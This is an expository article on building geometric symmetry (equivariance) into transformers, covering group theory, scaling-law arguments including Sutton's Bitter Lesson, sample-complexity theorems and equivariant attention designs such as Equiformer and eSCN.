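# Equivariance and transformers: can built-in symmetry make models both scalable and robust?

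## Two lines of research and the proposal to combine them

In an equivariant neural network, transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Rotating a molecule by 90 degrees, for example, also rotates the forces the network predicts on its atoms by 90 degrees. Designers can guarantee this by restricting the network's layers to operations that respect rotation. They can also let an ordinary network learn the pattern from examples, as most large models of recent years do. Those models are mainly transformers, a general-purpose architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation and that is now also used for images, proteins and much else.

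Research on equivariant networks and research on scaling up transformers were largely separate for years. Some researchers now want to combine them by building a geometric symmetry into a transformer's layers. They hope the resulting model will still improve steadily with more data and computing power, while needing less of both and failing less often on transformed or unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement about this proposal is part of an older one about inductive bias, which means anything in a model's design that favours some solutions over others before training.

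### Groups, actions and equivariance

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves some property of the object unchanged. Which transformations qualify depends on the task. In *Geometric Deep Learning*, a book-length account of the field, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) use reflection as an example. A tissue slide can go under the microscope either way up, so reflecting its image doesn't matter, but reflecting a road sign can change its meaning.

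The symmetries of an object form a group, which is a set of transformations with a rule for combining them. Combining two members must give another member (closure), and bracketing must not affect the result, so g(hk) = (gh)k (associativity). One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. All rotations of space form a group, and so do all reorderings of a list.

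A group action specifies what each member of the group does to the data. Applying h to x and then g must give the same result as applying the combined member gh. The same group can act differently on different quantities. For example, a rotation multiplies an atom's coordinates by a 3×3 matrix but leaves the molecule's energy unchanged.

A function f is equivariant to a group if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every member g of the group and every input x. The action of g on outputs can differ from its action on inputs. If every g leaves the outputs unchanged, the equation becomes f(g·x) = f(x), and f is invariant. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. Under rotation, the energy needs to be invariant and the forces equivariant.

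The four-pixel signal x = (5, 1, 0, 2) illustrates this. The pixels sit on a ring, so the left-hand neighbour of the first pixel is the last one. The group consists of shifts to the right by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. A shift by 1 followed by a shift by 3 puts every pixel back, so these two are inverses. A convolution slides one fixed filter along the signal. Here each output pixel equals twice the corresponding input pixel, plus that pixel's left-hand neighbour. The four outputs are 2·5 + 2 = 12, 2·1 + 5 = 7, 2·0 + 1 = 1 and 2·2 + 0 = 4.

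| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal | (5, 1, 0, 2) |
| Convolve the signal | (12, 7, 1, 4) |
| Shift the signal right by one | (2, 5, 1, 0) |
| Convolve the shifted signal | (4, 12, 7, 1) |
| Shift the earlier output right by one | (4, 12, 7, 1) |

The last two rows agree, as they would for any signal and any of the four shifts, and this property is called equivariance. If a final step adds up the four outputs, the total is invariant: it is 24 whether or not the signal has been shifted.

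A general linear layer from four pixels to four pixels is a matrix with 16 free weights. The convolution's matrix repeats the same weights in every row, moved one place along each time. Bronstein and colleagues point out that a linear layer commutes with shifts exactly when its matrix has this pattern, which leaves only four free weights. If a single entry is changed so that the first output takes three times its pixel instead of twice, the layer is no longer equivariant. The original signal now gives (17, 7, 1, 4), so the shifted signal should give (4, 17, 7, 1), but it gives (6, 12, 7, 1). The saving that advocates hope for starts with this sharing of weights, because there are fewer numbers to fit and the network does not have to relearn the same pattern at each position.

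The signal also splits into parts that shifts never mix. Its sum, 8, stays the same under every shift, while its alternating sum, 5 − 1 + 0 − 2 = 2, changes sign with each one-pixel shift. Mathematicians call the smallest such parts irreducible representations, or irreps, and many networks for three-dimensional data store their features in this form.

### From shifts to larger groups

Equivariance always holds with respect to a particular group. Convolving the reverse of the signal above, (2, 0, 1, 5), gives (9, 2, 2, 11), whereas reversing the original output gives (4, 1, 7, 12). The convolution is not equivariant to reflection because the filter uses each entry's left-hand neighbour but not its right-hand one.

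*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) provided the general fix and is the usual starting point of the modern line of work. Its layer applies a copy of the filter for each transformation in the group and keeps all the results. In the four-pixel case, that means adding the mirrored filter, which computes twice the pixel plus its right-hand neighbour. On the reversed signal, the mirrored filter gives (4, 1, 7, 12), the missing answer. Mirroring the input now mirrors both output maps and swaps them, so the pair is equivariant. For images, Cohen and Welling used four rotated copies of each filter, or eight with reflections, and reduced the number of independent filters to keep the parameter count about the same.

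On a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, their ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test images and the rotation-equivariant version 2.28%. A third network, which made its features invariant by discarding orientation after every layer, misclassified 3.21%. They had predicted this result. To recognize a face, a network must detect that the eyes and mouth are arranged correctly relative to each other, and it can't do this if an earlier layer has discarded the orientation of each part. Designers therefore tend to keep the inner layers equivariant and make only the final output invariant, if the task requires invariance.

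Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, foreshadowed the later dispute. Building in rotation and reflection symmetry cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. When both versions also trained on flipped and slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the errors were 5.61% and 4.94%, so the gap shrank from about three percentage points to two thirds of a point. The constraint helped even though the photographs were not truly symmetric, since most objects in them stand upright.

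The 2016 method worked only for discrete symmetry groups, such as quarter turns. Later researchers extended the idea to continuous rotations and to data on spheres, graphs and curved surfaces, and Bronstein and colleagues gathered these designs into one scheme. They modelled it on the Erlangen Programme of 1872, in which the mathematician Felix Klein classified geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged. Under the scheme, a designer first names the domain of the data and its symmetry group. The network then stacks equivariant linear layers with simple nonlinear functions between them, coarsens the signal along the way, and finishes with an invariant layer where needed. The scheme yields convolutional networks when the domain is a grid and the symmetries are shifts, and it also yields transformers.

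### The symmetry a transformer already has

A transformer represents its input as tokens, vectors that each stand for one piece of it, such as a fragment of a word, a patch of an image or an atom. Its central operation, self-attention, lets every token draw information from the others. The tokens form the rows of a matrix X, which three learned weight matrices turn into queries Q, keys K and values V. The layer compares each query with each key to get the scores S = QKᵀ/√d, where d is the dimension of a key. A softmax turns each row of S into positive weights that sum to one. The output is softmax(S)V, so each token receives a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on the tokens whose keys best match its query.

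Nothing in this calculation depends on the order of the rows, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves. If a permutation matrix P reorders the tokens, Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV, and the scores S become PSPᵀ. Softmax works row by row, so the weights are reordered in the same way, and the output is P·softmax(S)·Pᵀ·PV. Since PᵀP is the identity, this equals P·softmax(S)V, the old output in the new order. Self-attention is therefore equivariant to every permutation of its tokens, and ten tokens have 3,628,800 permutations.

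Permutation equivariance suits unordered data, and the *Set Transformer* (2018) uses it for problems where the input is a set. It does not suit sentences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens but mean different things. Designers of language models therefore break the symmetry by adding information about position to each token. Many of these models also use a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention of this kind is not permutation-equivariant even without position information.

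A standard transformer has no built-in geometric symmetry, but it still has biases, such as treating its tokens as a set or a sequence. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025) call their own plain transformer "hardly" free of biases, since it processes the surfaces of colliding objects as an unordered set and is permutation-equivariant by design. Their equivariant transformer also respects rotations, translations and reflections of space, so the two models differ in how much symmetry is built in.

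### The case for building in less

The best-known argument against adding such structure is a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton sees one pattern repeating over 70 years of AI. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from people who give a general method, search or learning, far more computation. The essay's cases are chess, where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game; Go, which followed 20 years later; and speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method designed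 for today's computing budget is a poor guide to what will work with a larger one.

Sutton explicitly lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. Yet in the same essay he writes that modern computer vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and he counts this as a success for the general approach. Convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, and Sutton gives no rule for telling acceptable symmetries from harmful ones.

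The rotation symmetry of an isolated molecule also differs from a chess heuristic in being exact. No amount of further data will contradict it, whereas a program with enough search will find positions where the heuristic is wrong. This weakens the claim that built-in knowledge must eventually hold a model back, at least for exact symmetries. It does not answer Sutton's other objection, that such knowledge complicates a method and makes it harder to run at scale.

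The vision transformer, published a year and a half after the essay, is the case people now cite most often. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches (196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a 224 by 224 image) and fed them as a sequence of tokens to a nearly unmodified transformer. Convolutional networks have locality and shift equivariance in every layer, while the vision transformer keeps these only in the small sub-networks that process each patch separately. Attention covers the whole image, and the position vectors begin training with no information about which patches are neighbours.

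The transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers scored higher, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". One of their models, trained on Google's in-house set of 303 million images, reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same set, using about a fifteenth of the computing time. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states the lesson as "scalability trumps inductive biases".

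The experiment is narrower than the slogan. It removed locality and shift equivariance together, and it used photographs, where shifts are only approximately a symmetry because objects get cut off at the edges. It did not compare a transformer that has an exact symmetry with one that lacks it. The paper also notes that the training schedule and the optimiser affect how much computing a model needs.

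### Scaling laws, and two ways of being ahead

"Wins at scale" can be stated more precisely using a scaling law, which is a power law that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For compute, the law is loss = F / C^γ, where the loss measures the model's error, C is the amount of computation used in training, and F and γ are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, with the prefactor F setting its height and the exponent γ its slope. Researchers fit similar laws for the amount of data and the size of the model.

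Suppose two models share an exponent of 0.25, but the first has half the prefactor of the second. The first model's loss is then half as large at every compute budget. The second model needs 16 times the compute to match it, because 16 to the power 0.25 is 2. This factor of 16 can be worth a great deal of money, but it doesn't grow with the budget.

A difference in the exponent, by contrast, changes the ratio between two models' losses as compute grows. For example, model A might have an exponent of 0.25, and model B an exponent of 0.30 and a prefactor twice as large. If compute is measured in multiples of some small starting budget, model B starts with double the loss, catches up after about a millionfold increase in compute, and has the lower loss from then on. A comparison at small budgets would therefore favor model A, even though model B is better at sufficiently large ones.

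In these terms, Sutton's history implies that the general method will have the better exponent. There is also an argument for the opposite prediction. Training narrows down a space of possible functions, and Brehmer and colleagues argue that an equivariant model starts from the subspace that already obeys the symmetry, so all its training can go into refining the answer. They add that only measurement can decide until there is a full theory of scaling laws. On their own test problem, the equivariant model's advantage was in the prefactor.

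Most studies measure compute in nominal FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations implied by the architecture. Running time also depends on how efficiently the chip performs those operations, so a model that needs fewer FLOPs than another can still take longer to run.

### Four things that people call robustness

Advocates often give robustness as a second reason for building in symmetry. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, a NeurIPS tutorial (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025), lists "robustness" and generalisation outside the training distribution on one line. Robustness covers at least four properties, and equivariance relates to each differently.

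Robustness to the symmetry's own transformations follows from the definition. If a classifier is exactly invariant to rotation, rotating the input cannot change its answer. Only the exactness of the implementation needs checking, since rounding and the pixel grid can introduce small errors. This robustness is more a matter of consistency than accuracy, because a wrong answer stays wrong in every orientation.

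Under a distribution shift, the test data may come from another hospital's scanner or contain larger molecules than any in the training set. Equivariance gives a guarantee only where the shift consists of the group's own transformations, as when the training objects all stand upright and the test objects lie on their sides. The guarantee doesn't cover a change of scanner. The constraint might still help by leading the network to features that carry over, but that is a guess that needs to be tested.

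Corruption means noise, blur, missing pixels or faulty readings, which generally destroy information. They can't be undone exactly, so they lack the inverses that a group requires, and no symmetry group will cover them.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. An attacker who can only rotate an image gains nothing against an exactly rotation-invariant model. But invariance may help an attacker who can change individual pixels, because an altered image that fools the model in one orientation will, by definition, fool it in all of them.

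### The proposal in five premises

The case for equivariant transformers at scale rests on five claims, and each can fail without the others.

1. **The task has a known symmetry.** For the forces between atoms, physics supplies one. For photographs it holds roughly, and for most text it is hard to name any geometric symmetry at all. A symmetry that the data or the task respects only in part is a broken symmetry. Sometimes the break lies in the dataset: Jegelka and Tahmasebi warn that the objects in some benchmarks already come in a standard pose.
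2. **Building the symmetry in saves data or compute.** The comparison has to be with cheaper ways to the same end. Data augmentation trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of the examples. A symmetry loss adds a penalty during training for departures from equivariance. Canonicalisation turns each input to a standard pose before an ordinary network processes it. A saving over a network with none of these proves little.
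3. **The saving survives scale.** A better prefactor with an equal exponent would be enough. A worse exponent would hand the advantage to the ordinary model at some budget, though perhaps at one that nobody can afford.
4. **The constraint improves robustness.** For the symmetry's own transformations this is true by construction. For the other three meanings it needs evidence, one meaning at a time.
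5. **The cost on hardware is bearable.** Chips and software suit the large, uniform matrix multiplications of standard transformers. An equivariant layer that breaks its work into many small operations can lose in running time what it saved in arithmetic.

The fourth premise is unnecessary if efficiency is the only goal. Someone who wants a guarantee under rotation, for example in a robot or a medical scanner, might accept the extra computation even if the third premise fails.

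Brehmer and colleagues are among those who argue for the proposal. They conclude from their scaling experiments that symmetry-aware models can be a sensible choice even with large budgets for data and compute. Sutton's general argument and the practice of several prominent teams count against it. The developers of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, for example, chose a non-equivariant design with data augmentation. Jegelka and Tahmasebi leave the question open at the end of their tutorial. They write that specialised models may prove unnecessary at scale, but that equivariance can still improve scaling laws and efficiency.

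## What theory proves about the benefit of symmetry

For simple models, theorists can prove how much data a built-in symmetry saves and how the saving changes with scale. Their results are exact for linear regression, fairly sharp for kernel methods and loose for neural networks.

### Averaging over the group

For a task whose correct answer is invariant, averaging any predictor f over the group gives a new predictor f̄, where f̄(x) is the mean of f(g·x) over every transformation g. This f̄ is invariant because transforming x only reorders the terms in the mean. The remainder, f − f̄, averages to zero over each orbit, the set of all transformed copies of one input.

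In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved that the test error of f exceeds that of its orbit average f̄ by exactly the mean square of the remainder, f − f̄. The target and f̄ are both constant along an orbit, while the remainder averages to zero there, so the cross term in the squared error vanishes and the remainder can only add error. The same result holds for equivariant targets if the average applies the inverse of g to each output.

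Suppose a predictor on the four-pixel ring computes 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Averaging it over the four shifts gives every pixel a weight of 1.5 and removes a remainder with weights (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). If the pixels are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the remainder has a mean square of 1.5² + 3·0.5² = 3. Averaging therefore lowers the test error by 3, whatever the correct invariant function is.

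The theorem assumes squared error, noise that averages to zero whatever the input, and a target that obeys the symmetry exactly. The symmetry group must be compact, which includes finite groups and rotations but excludes the group of all translations of space. Inputs must also be equally likely in every orientation, which often fails in practice. For example, a predictor might be exactly right on upright images and 2 too high on upside-down ones. Averaging its predictions for each image and the same image turned upside down makes it 1 too high on both. If half the test images are upside down, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1, but if all of them are upright, it raises the error from 0 to 1.

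### A regression with eight inputs

The size of the remainder after training depends on the model and the data. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated it for linear regression. Suppose eight inputs sit on a ring, each an independent normal variable with variance 1. The target is a linear function that stays the same under every cyclic shift, so its eight weights are equal. A learner fits the weights by least squares to 20 samples with a noise variance of 1.

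The excess risk is the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. With d free weights, n samples and noise variance σ², it equals σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided n is larger than d + 1. With 20 samples and σ² = 1, a learner that ignores the symmetry fits eight weights and has an excess risk of 8/11, or about 0.73, while one that builds it in fits a single weight and has an excess risk of 1/18, or about 0.06. The learner that ignores the symmetry would need 153 samples to match that lower risk.

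Averaging the unconstrained fit afterwards removes most of its error. By Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem, the reduction is σ²·dim A/(n − d − 1), where dim A counts the independent directions that average to zero. Here dim A is 7, so averaging lowers the error by 7/11, to 1/11. Imposing the constraint from the start is still better, because the learner never has to estimate those seven directions.

| Samples | Unconstrained | Averaged after the fit | Constrained from the start |
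|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.727 | 0.0909 | 0.0556 |
| 200 | 0.0419 | 0.00524 | 0.00505 |
| 2,000 | 0.00402 | 0.000502 | 0.000501 |

With plenty of data, the risk in every column falls as 1/n, and the ratio between the unconstrained and constrained risks settles at 8. In scaling-law terms, the symmetry improves the prefactor but doesn't change the exponent. The absolute gap also shrinks as data grows, and at 2,000 samples it is below 0.004, which many users wouldn't notice.

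The benefit in this example does not depend on the number of transformations in the group. The ring has 8 shifts, while the group of all reorderings of eight inputs has 40,320 members, but both force the weights to be equal and so give the same benefit. A symmetry that only flips the sign of one input removes one direction, and averaging over it gains just 1/11.

The theorem also covers linear models with more weights than training examples, a situation common in neural networks. With four samples instead of 20, the averaging step removes an error equal to a fifth of the squared length of the target's weight vector, even when the data contain no noise.

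### Finite and continuous groups

Linear functions are a narrow class. Kernel ridge regression can fit any smooth function: it predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, with a penalty on complicated solutions. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, derived how fast its error falls when the kernel is invariant:

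excess risk ∝ (σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here s is the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of derivatives it has. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits, in which all transformed copies of an input count as one point. They also proved that no other method can have a better worst-case rate.

A finite group divides V by the number of its members and leaves d unchanged. This is equivalent to multiplying the number of samples by the same factor, which is m² for cyclic shifts of an m-by-m image and m! for reorderings of m items. A continuous group also lowers d. For m points in space, rotations and translations reduce it from 3m to 3m − 6.

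Lowering the dimension d improves the exponent by an amount that depends on the number of points. For three points and s = 6, the dimension falls from 9 to 3 and the exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.80. For fifty points, the dimension falls from 150 to 144. The theorem requires s to be more than half the dimension, so s = 6 is too small here. With s = 100, the exponent rises from 0.571 to 0.581.

Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* that, for kernels on a sphere, the gain from invariance depends on the sample size and approaches the size of the group only as the amount of data grows without limit. For permutations of m points, the group's size is m!, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty points, and the gain on a real dataset may be much smaller.

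### The price of a wrong symmetry

All of this assumes that the target obeys the symmetry. Suppose instead that the eight true weights in the regression are not quite equal, and that their squared differences from the common value sum to 0.1. The constrained learner cannot represent these differences, which also act as extra noise in the fit, so its excess risk becomes 0.1 + 1.1/(n − 2).

At 20 samples this is 0.16, still far below the unconstrained learner's 0.73. The two learners are level at 0.114 with 79 samples, and the unconstrained one does better with more. Sutton described this pattern, but it appears in the regression only because the built-in symmetry is slightly wrong, and when the symmetry is exact, the unconstrained learner never overtakes the other.

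Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, put this trade-off in general form. They let a model respect only a fraction λ of the transformations, and let it depart from exact symmetry by up to a tolerance ε. For a finite group, enough data and ε = 0, their bound on the total error contains two terms that depend on λ:

C²λ^(2/k) + C₁/√(nλ)

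The constant k is the dimension of the group, in a sense that also applies to finite groups. The left-hand term bounds the approximation error, which is the error of the best function the model can represent, and grows as the designer imposes more symmetry. The right-hand term bounds the generalisation error, which is the gap between performance on the training data and on new data, and shrinks with more symmetry. The best λ minimises the sum of the two terms. For k = 1, it is proportional to n^(−1/5), so with 100,000 times as much data, the best amount of symmetry is a tenth as large.

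That figure shouldn't guide anyone's design, though the direction of the trade-off is more credible. The constant C depends on how quickly the target varies, not on how far it departs from the symmetry, so following the formula can mean dropping part of a symmetry that holds exactly. An intermediate result in the same paper does measure that departure, and it correctly gives zero approximation error for a symmetric target. Petrache and Trivedi don't expect the optimum to be sharp at this level of generality, and their bounds exclude the group of all permutations.

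### When augmentation leads to the same model

In the regression, data augmentation reaches the same solution as building in the symmetry, without a special architecture. Suppose an unconstrained learner trains on all eight shifts of every sample. Shifting the weight vector then leaves the training loss unchanged. Since the loss has only one minimum, the weights at that minimum must also be unchanged by shifts. Among such weight vectors, the augmented loss ranks candidates exactly as the original loss does. The learner therefore arrives at the constrained solution, with its excess risk of 1/18, after processing eight times the data.

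This argument fails for ordinary neural networks, whose loss has many minima. If one minimum is not symmetric, its mirror image is another minimum, and training may reach either. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) notes that theorists have proved the equivalence for linear and kernel models, but have only local guarantees for networks with nonlinear activations.

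Averaging the predictions of many networks can produce an equivariant result even when the individual networks are not equivariant. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) studies the mean prediction of networks that start from different random weights. It takes the limit of infinitely wide layers, in which training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. In the simplest networks, rotating both of the kernel's inputs leaves its value unchanged. With full augmentation, the training set contains every rotation of each example, so rotating the set only reorders it. The ensemble's mean is therefore equivariant throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

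They tested this on the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs far from the training data, the mean prediction of large ensembles of wide networks varied across the four orientations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for single networks.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* drops the requirement of infinite width and allows random augmentation with any compact group. The result requires an initial weight distribution that respects the symmetry, which ordinary Gaussian initialisation can provide, and an architecture that isn't biased against the symmetry. For example, a convolutional filter with a lopsided shape violates the second condition for rotations. If both conditions hold, networks related by the symmetry receive updates related in the same way on average,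 so the ensemble as a whole stays symmetric.

These theorems establish that predictions are consistent, but not that they are accurate. An untrained ensemble is already consistent, although its predictions are useless. The theorems also concern the exact mean over all initialisations, and Gerken and Kessel's bound implies that halving the tolerated deviation takes about four times as many networks. Neither result gives any guarantee for a single very large transformer.

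Augmenting data with every transformation in a group is impossible for continuous groups and impractical for large finite ones. In *Data Augmentation*, Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) studied how many transformations are enough for estimators that fit the coefficients of r fixed basis functions. The invariant functions in the span of this basis form a space of dimension r_inv. A random sample of about r/r_inv transformations gives the same worst-case error rate as the whole group. For linear functions of eight inputs, where the symmetry is reordering the inputs, r is 8 and r_inv is 1, so about eight random reorderings can give the same rate as all 40,320.

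The saving is smaller for richer models. Tahmasebi and Jegelka counted all functions up to a given complexity (r) and the invariant ones among them (r_inv). For a finite group, the ratio r/r_inv approaches the size of the group as the functions get more complicated, so a sufficiently flexible estimator may need nearly every transformation. Tahmasebi and colleagues also proved that, if the function class is rich enough, augmentation must use the full group to achieve exact invariance. Partial augmentation can match the accuracy of full augmentation but does not guarantee exact invariance.

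Augmentation can also change the distribution of the training data. The bound in *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) includes a term for the size of this change, which increases when upright photographs are turned upside down but not when a set is reordered. None of these results establish how many copies a particular architecture needs to learn a particular symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies that question experimentally.

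### Why the exponent should barely change

The exponent matters most in the dispute about scale, and the leading geometric theory predicts that symmetry will hardly affect it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that a network maps its inputs onto a surface of relatively low dimension d, which keeps only the features the task needs. A model with N parameters can divide this surface into about N small cubes of side s, so N = s^(−d).

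If the model fits a straight-line approximation within each cube, its error there is proportional to s². The squared loss is then proportional to s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d). The exponent for model size is therefore about 4/d, and architecture affects it only by changing d.

A molecule of n atoms has 3n coordinates, and factoring out rotations removes three dimensions. For 20 atoms, the predicted exponent rises from 4/60 to 4/57, or from 0.067 to 0.070. For 100 atoms, it rises by 1%. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because an ordinary network that has learned to ignore orientation has already dropped those three dimensions.

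The prefactor advantage that Brehmer and colleagues found fits this prediction. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) measured much larger differences in exponent between architectures for interatomic potentials. They point out that three rotational dimensions out of roughly 3n cannot account for these differences and call for a theory that explains them.

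The geometric theory leaves some room for a larger effect. Sharma and Kaplan derive 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, and a target with a simple structure can exceed it. For GPT-type language models, the measured exponent corresponded to a dimension of about 53, while their direct estimate was at least 90. They also showed that when the loss is a sum over independent parts, the exponent depends on the dimension of the largest part, not on the total dimension.

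Something similar could happen in molecules, where much of the energy comes from interactions between near neighbours. An atom with four neighbours has 12 relative coordinates. Removing rotations leaves 9, which would raise the exponent from 0.33 to 0.44. This is a conjecture. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the parts are not independent, and a non-equivariant network can also exploit locality.

*Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) raises a more basic objection to explaining exponents by dimension. It examines modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The solution to this task is a group orbit, not a smooth surface, so it has no intrinsic dimension, although standard estimators still return a plausible number on perturbed data. The fitted exponent looks stable for a clock of one size but varies by about half between sizes, which the dimension-based derivation doesn't explain. This counts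 against dimension as a universal explanation, but the task is small and purely algebraic, so the result doesn't explain the exponents of molecular models.

### From the theorems to a trained transformer

The sharp results above concern models with fixed features or a fixed kernel, whereas a transformer learns its features during training. General bounds that apply to neural networks are too loose to predict their errors. For example, the main term in Petrache and Trivedi's bound falls as n^(−1/d) without symmetry, where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension of the data. With a billion samples and 60 dimensions, that factor is 0.71. A symmetry that removes three dimensions lowers it to 0.70.

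The theory mostly omits optimisation as well. The regression and kernel theorems assume that the learner finds the best fit, which a formula provides. Training a transformer is a search, and constraining the weights might make good solutions easier or harder to reach. Ordinary training might also favour nearly symmetric solutions without built-in symmetry, a possibility that Elesedy and Zaidi raise against earlier worst-case bounds. If it does, building symmetry into the architecture adds less benefit.

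The theorems also guarantee little under a distribution shift outside the group. Suppose the regression's inputs vary together more at test time than in training, so that the variance of their common component is 100 times larger. Cyclic shifts still leave the distribution unchanged, and the constraint is still correct. But the error in the constrained model's one remaining weight now counts 100 times as much, so its excess risk rises from 0.06 to 5.6. The unconstrained model's excess risk rises from 0.73 to 9.7, so the constrained model's advantage shrinks from thirteenfold to less than twofold.

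## How a symmetry is built into a transformer, and what it costs

To make a transformer equivariant, a designer has to change every step that treats one direction in space differently from another. Suppose a token holds a velocity, a vector of three numbers, and an ordinary layer multiplies it by a learned 3×3 matrix W. Equivariance requires W to commute with every rotation, and the only 3×3 matrices that do so are multiples of the identity. The layer can therefore lengthen or shorten the velocity and add several vectors in learned proportions, but it can't treat the x-component differently from the y-component. Nonlinear functions raise the same problem, since setting negative components to zero has a different effect in each orientation.

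Attention needs less change. Suppose that rotating the input multiplies every query and every key by the same orthogonal matrix R, meaning that RᵀR = I. As Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, show in one line, the score (or logit) of a query and a key then stays the same:

(Rq)·(Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = qᵀk = q·k

The softmax weights stay the same too. The values rotate with the input, so their weighted average also rotates, as equivariance requires. Four families of design satisfy these conditions, and each has a different bottleneck.

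### Irreps and tensor products

Many equivariant transformers for molecules use one token per atom and build its features from irreducible representations (irreps) of the rotations of space. Each irrep has a degree L (0, 1, 2 and so on) and 2L + 1 components. A degree-0 feature is a single number that rotation doesn't change, such as a charge, and a degree-1 feature is an ordinary vector. A degree-2 feature has five components and can describe how a cloud of charge is elongated. Higher degrees record finer angular detail. Storing every degree up to L takes (L + 1)² numbers per channel, which is 9 for L = 2 and 49 for L = 6. A rotation multiplies the components of each degree by a matrix and never mixes degrees.

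The network has to mix them, however, or it could not even compute the angle between two vectors. It does so with a tensor product, which combines a feature f of degree L₁ and a feature g of degree L₂ into a feature h of degree L₃:

h(m₃) = Σ C(m₁, m₂, m₃) · f(m₁) · g(m₂)

The sum runs over all components m₁ of f and m₂ of g. The Clebsch-Gordan coefficients C are fixed numbers that ensure h rotates correctly, and they are zero unless L₃ lies between |L₁ − L₂| and L₁ + L₂. For example, multiplying each component of one ordinary vector by each component of another gives nine products. The coefficients combine these into the dot product (degree 0, one number), the cross product (degree 1, three numbers) and a degree-2 feature (five numbers).

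The network passes information from one atom to another by taking the tensor product of the sender's features with the spherical harmonics of the direction between the two atoms. Spherical harmonics turn a direction into features of every degree. The SE(3)-Transformer of 2020 computed its attention weights from dot products between irreps, and these dot products are invariant by the argument above. Equiformer, which Yi-Lun Liao and Tess Smidt published in 2023, instead computes degree-0 features for each pair of atoms and passes them through a small network and a softmax to get the weights. Rotation doesn't change the degree-0 features, so it doesn't change the weights. The messages that the weights multiply still contain all degrees.

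The tensor product requires the most computation. With features up to degree L, there are about L³ combinations of input, filter and output degrees, and each combination has a table with on the order of L³ coefficients. The total computation therefore grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies it by 64. For this reason, most such networks stopped at degree 1 or 2.

*Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs* (Passaro and Zitnick, 2023) removes most of this work with a rotation. Before combining features, its network, eSCN, rotates them so that the line between the two atoms points along a fixed axis. Rotating about that axis doesn't change the line's direction, so the direction's spherical harmonics are all zero except the m = 0 component of each degree. The remaining coefficients connect an input component m only with the output components m and −m. This eliminates the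 sums over the filter's degree, the filter's components and the input's components. Only the input degree, the output degree and the output component still vary, so the number of operations falls to order L³, and doubling L multiplies it by 8.

The method is exact. Once the line between the atoms is fixed, the only remaining freedom is rotation about that line, which is a planar rotation. The layer is equivariant to this rotation if it mixes each pair of coefficients (m, −m) with a 2×2 matrix whose rows are (a, −b) and (b, a), because such a matrix is a planar rotation combined with a rescaling, and planar rotations commute. The network learns a and b, applies the matrix and rotates the result back.

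*EquiformerV2* (Liao, Wood and colleagues, 2023) put this operation, which takes less computation, into Equiformer and raised the maximum degree to 6 or 8 on a large dataset of catalysts, where anything above 2 had been impractical. For each pair of neighbouring atoms, the network joins the two atoms' features, rotates them and applies the planar layer. Part of the output sets the attention weight, and the rest becomes the message, which the network multiplies by the weight and rotates back. This substitution alone was not enough to beat Passaro and Zitnick's network, and Liao and colleagues also had to adapt the normalisation and the nonlinear functions to the higher degrees.

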